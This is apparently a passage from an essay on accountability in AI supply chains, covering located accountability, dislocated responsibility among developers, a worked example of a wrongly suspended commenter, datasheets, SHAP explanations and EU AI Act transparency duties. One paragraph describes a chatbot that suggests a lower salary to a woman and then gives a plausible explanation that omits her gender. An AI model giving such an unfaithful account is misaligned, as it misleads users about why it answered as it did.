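A case from a large law firm shows how hard this can be. The firm's lawyers told Suchman's team that the staff who coded documents for a database did mindless work, but the team watched the coders and found that the work took a good deal of interpretation and judgement. While the team was designing a tool with the coders' supervisor, the firm's director of technology told the team that management might send the work to the Philippines and asked them not to tell her. They kept his secret, but went through their report on her department with her before giving it to him. In the report, they argued that the firm would lose the value of the coders' work by outsourcing it. The coders then found their own ways to cut costs and kept their jobs, at least for a time.

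The team answered to the supervisor for how they described her staff, which is more than many designers would have done, but she still didn't know that their jobs were at risk. A designer who accepts located accountability knows whom she must answer to, but she may have conflicting obligations to people with very different amounts of power.

### How modular development moves responsibility elsewhere

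Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. An AI product often combines modules from several organisations. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. All but one were men. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was a job for someone else in the chain.

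Whom they held responsible depended on where they worked in the supply chain. One man far from the end user compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer who had built a machine-translation demo from existing parts would not take full responsibility for the framework, which others had written, and expected the client to deal with biased translations. Nearer the user, the technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was relieved that programme managers handled the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Each answer is fairly reasonable, but if all three men had worked on the same product, nobody would have checked it for bias.

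Companies also gave ethics paperwork low status. Some had contractors fill in model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses and limits, although a temporary worker may know little about either. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares the industry to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for the sweatshops that made its shoes on the grounds that subcontractors ran them. He writes that OpenAI used the same argument to deny responsibility for the low pay of people who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT.

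Some developers did act. One team removed parts of its software that made it easy to turn a program that detects faces into one that identifies people. The woman in the study worked for a team whose client wanted "object tracking" in a garment factory. She watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have recorded anyone taking a break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. This was probably good for those workers, but the client may never have learned why the project stalled, and could take the videos to another supplier.

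The interviews show how developers justify their position, but not how often harm results. The researchers also recruited some participants through existing contacts. Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward.

| Approach | What people would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Work within the modules | Each company adds what it knows to a model card that travels with the model | People harmed by the system still have no say |
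| Strengthen the connections | Customers ask suppliers about consent and annotators' pay, and write obligations into contracts | Harmful uses become harder but remain possible |
| Reject modularity | Developers build a system for one setting together with everyone it will affect | The work is slow and investors dislike it |

As an example of rejecting modularity, they describe a project in which a team met community health workers in North Carolina every week for 19 months to create a patient intake form. Nobody could make a foundation model this way. For an organisation that rents a model, the most practical option is to strengthen its connections with suppliers, who have to take a customer's questions more seriously than a stranger's.

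### Tracing one suspended account

Suppose a newspaper buys moderation software from a small firm, which built it on a rented language model. In one month, a woman posts 20 harmless comments about family life and mentions her wife in each. The software marks three as sexual, and the website suspends her account.

Four organisations contributed to this. A data supplier discarded every web page containing a word on a list, as the makers of C4 did, and so lost many ordinary pages about lesbians. The model maker trained on the remaining text, and its model wrongly flags 6 per cent of harmless comments that mention a same-sex partner, compared with 2 per cent of other harmless comments. The software firm chose to class anyone with three flags in a month as a persistent offender, and the newspaper switched on automatic suspension.

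If the model's mistakes are independent and its error rate is $p$, someone who posts 20 harmless comments loses her account with probability

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

This is about 0.7 per cent when $p$ is 0.02 and 11.5 per cent when $p$ is 0.06. A threefold difference in errors becomes a sixteenfold difference in suspensions. The model maker doesn't know about the three-flag rule and the software firm doesn't know about the unequal error rates, so neither would find the larger gap by testing only its own part.

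| Organisation | How it could have known | What it could have done | Could the woman reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | By reading a sample of the discarded pages | Kept the harmless ones, or published the list | No, she has no way to identify it |
| Model maker | By testing comments that mention same-sex partners | Retrained the model, or warned its customers | Hardly, because she isn't its customer |
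| Software firm | By testing the model and the rule together | Changed the rule | Only through the newspaper |
| Newspaper | By checking whom it suspended | Had a person review each suspension | Yes |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that an organisation that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers created because the suppliers keep them confidential, the suppliers don't know about them either, or the risk appears only when someone combines the parts, as it did here. The paper proposes keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, while also holding suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

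That seems right in this case, because the newspaper can restore the account in minutes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in AI supply chains. The newspaper would provide recourse by lifting the suspension, repair by republishing the comments, and reparation perhaps by refunding part of the woman's subscription. It could have a person check suspensions to prevent more wrongful ones on its own site, but only the model maker could prevent the same errors on all the other sites.

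*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic, listing nine kinds of condition under which people cannot achieve accountability for AI, including gaps between organisations. In this example, however, each organisation made a decision that somebody could have made differently, and the main difficulty is finding out who made it. Even finding out may not be enough. According to an article reviewed at Jotwell, a site for legal scholarship, these supply chains keep changing and increasingly depend on a few very large providers. If the newspaper traced the errors to one of these providers, it might have nobody else to buy from.

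### Datasheets and reflexive documentation

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what people should use it for. The model maker could have learned about the word list before training from a datasheet provided by the data supplier.

Even then, the model maker might not have acted, because an engineer who reads about a problem may still ignore it when her product is late.

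Many companies never write a datasheet. For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) observed work at data companies in Argentina and Bulgaria and drew on 30 interviews, including some with engineers who buy such data. Several people saw documentation as extra work that delayed their real tasks. On a short project at the Argentine company, a client might buy 80 hours of work, and documentation could take 20 of them. An intern auditing the Bulgarian company thought it would document more if customers demanded it, but she had never heard of a customer doing so.

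Even a complete datasheet can omit the most important decision. A western European client asked the Bulgarian company for photographs of faces in five ethnic groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The company's founder thought it "very debatable" that these groups could classify people around the world, but collected what the client had asked for. A datasheet would list the groups but probably wouldn't record that the client had imposed them or that the founder doubted them.

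Miceli and colleagues propose reflexive documentation, in which data workers, managers and clients create a shared record that is passed between their companies. These groups would examine their unequal positions, the assumptions of their field (for example, that every face belongs to one ethnic group), and the belief that engineers stand outside what they study. Clients may resist this. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna found in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) that people who publish computer vision datasets value impartiality at the expense of positionality.

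Workers may also have reasons to resist. The Argentine company recorded who had made each mistake, even when someone corrected it before the client noticed. An annotator who thinks her manager will use the record against her is unlikely to write her doubts in it, so the company should keep records of doubts separate from records of mistakes.

Miceli and colleagues did not try out their proposal or test whether datasheets change decisions, and they warn that a legal requirement to document could become an administrative exercise. A company that builds models could check for this by recording whether its team rejected each dataset, changed it or kept it unchanged after reading the datasheet. If a hundred datasheets led to no rejections or changes, the company would know that they were not affecting its decisions.

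### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Documentation mostly helps other developers. Bardzell's self-disclosure was for users, who would see a system's assumptions and be able to challenge them, as Amazon's link partly allowed. The nearest technical equivalent is a feature-importance method, which gives each input a number for its influence on a result. A popular one, SHAP, requires the numbers to add up:

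$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for one person, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$.

In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue that this requirement reflects a preference for mathematical neatness over the complexity of real data. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default for a homeowner with a full-time job. The prediction stays at 10 per cent for someone who only rents or only works part-time, but rises to 50 per cent for someone who does both. SHAP averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be added. With the full-time homeowner as the baseline, renting adds nothing if it comes first and 40 percentage points if it comes second, so its contribution is 20 points. Part-time work also contributes 20 points, so the explanation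 is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50.

A full-time job would lower a part-time tenant's risk by 40 points, but she would conclude that it would lower it by only 20. The two contributions add up to the correct total, but neither corresponds to anything that could happen to her. The plaintiffs Crenshaw wrote about similarly objected when a court divided their treatment into a race claim and a sex claim.

People usually can't change one input without changing others. Hancox-Li and Kumar criticise a test in which researchers judged explanations of loan decisions by setting one feature to its average and leaving the others alone. If someone moves to full-time work, her income and childcare costs will probably change too.

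Hancox-Li and Kumar see another value judgement in how easily developers can add SHAP to a program without knowing how it works. In one user study they cite, many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but could not describe what the charts showed. Hancox-Li and Kumar would test explanations on the people who need them, involve marginalised groups in designing them, and show several explanations where methods disagree. They also suggest charts designed to prevent a single authoritative reading. Such charts might make a data scientist more careful, but a rejected loan applicant needs to know what to do next, and an ambiguous chart could benefit the lender.

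Feminist work on explainable AI puts more emphasis on people's ability to respond to a system. In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) want explanations to develop "response-ability", the capacity to evaluate a system critically and respond to it. They want designers to ask who benefits from an explanation, who can use it and what it leaves out. *Explaining the ghosts* (2023) extends this to the hidden labour behind a system, such as annotators' work.

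The suspended commenter needs a notice that identifies the three comments and the three-flag rule, and a button that sends her objection to a person who can restore the account. A list of influential words would be of little use to her. Both papers are conceptual, so they offer no evidence that explanations like the notice work. Klumbytė and colleagues also leave open how far profit-making systems could adopt an openly political approach.

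### What a language model would have to show its users

A user can easily ask a language model to explain an answer, but the explanation is more generated text and may have little to do with what produced the answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request, and it suggests less than it would to a man with the same experience. If she asks why, it may give a sensible account of the job market without mentioning her gender.

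To let her challenge this, the company would have to show her what the chatbot has stored about her and which instructions applied to the conversation. Some chatbots already let users view and delete saved facts. That helps if those facts are wrong, but the model may also respond to clues about her sex in the conversation that aren't among the saved facts.

She would learn more from a comparison. The company could offer a button that generates the answer ten times with the details about her and ten times without them, since a single pair of answers might differ by chance. If the suggestions averaged £41,000 with her details and £45,000 without them, she would have reason to distrust the lower figure, whatever explanation the chatbot gave. She could then tell it to ignore those details. The test would not detect the effect of clues in her writing style, and twenty answers cost more to generate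 than one, so the company might offer it only for questions about topics such as pay or health.

Her correction would change her own conversation but not the model, so other women would still get the lower figure. The company would need to collect these comparisons from users who agreed to share them, look for patterns, and publish what it had changed.

### Transparency duties in the European Union

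The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. According to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to give technical information since August 2025 to businesses that build on those models. This information could help the moderation firm.

The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that they cover AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes. In general, people should be able to learn that they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so that duty now applies too.

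The stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. The date for AI inside regulated products such as lifts is August 2028.

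None of these transparency duties would get the suspended woman her account back. Article 50 does not cover a filter that neither exchanges messages with her nor generates content. If the newspaper answered her complaint with a chatbot, Article 50 would require that she be able to tell it was one.

Article 85 of the Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, but it doesn't entitle them to compensation or a new decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. This right may be of little use before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems are among the postponed sections. A comment filter probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

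An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may be more useful to her. It lets people see and correct data about themselves and claim compensation for damage caused by violations of the regulation. They can also ask for a person to review some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects. A newspaper could argue that losing a commenting account has no such effect.

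### Disclosure without the power to compel change

An objection to all these instruments is that accountability requires someone who can demand an answer and impose a consequence. A company can publish a datasheet, a model card and an error rate, and then change nothing. Disclosure may even protect the company, which can tell an unhappy customer that the documentation listed the limitations. The objection also applies to Suchman's located accountability, because her team chose to show the supervisor their report and the supervisor could not have made them do it.

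This is correct about what accountability means, but people can't demand a change if they don't know what to ask for, and publicity sometimes works without compulsion. The companies whose face-analysis programs Buolamwini and Gebru tested reduced the programs' errors although no court had ordered them to. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said that his company had dropped a customer after news reports about the customer's unethical use of its software, because a bad reputation costs money. Publicity has much less effect on an organisation like the Dutch tax office, since the parents could not switch to another one.

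Disclosure therefore works best when someone already has the power to act on it. Before it signs a contract, the newspaper could require the moderation firm to report error rates for the whole system, including the three-flag rule, and reserve the right to cancel without penalty if harmless commenters in one group lose their accounts more than twice as often as those in another. Its readers' panel could have the right to see the figures and invoke the cancellation clause. The moderation firm could ask the model maker for similar terms. A small customer will have little influence over a very large provider, but several publishers negotiating together would have more.

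The newspaper should restore the woman's account first and argue with its suppliers about the cost afterwards, as a shop does when it refunds a customer for a faulty kettle.
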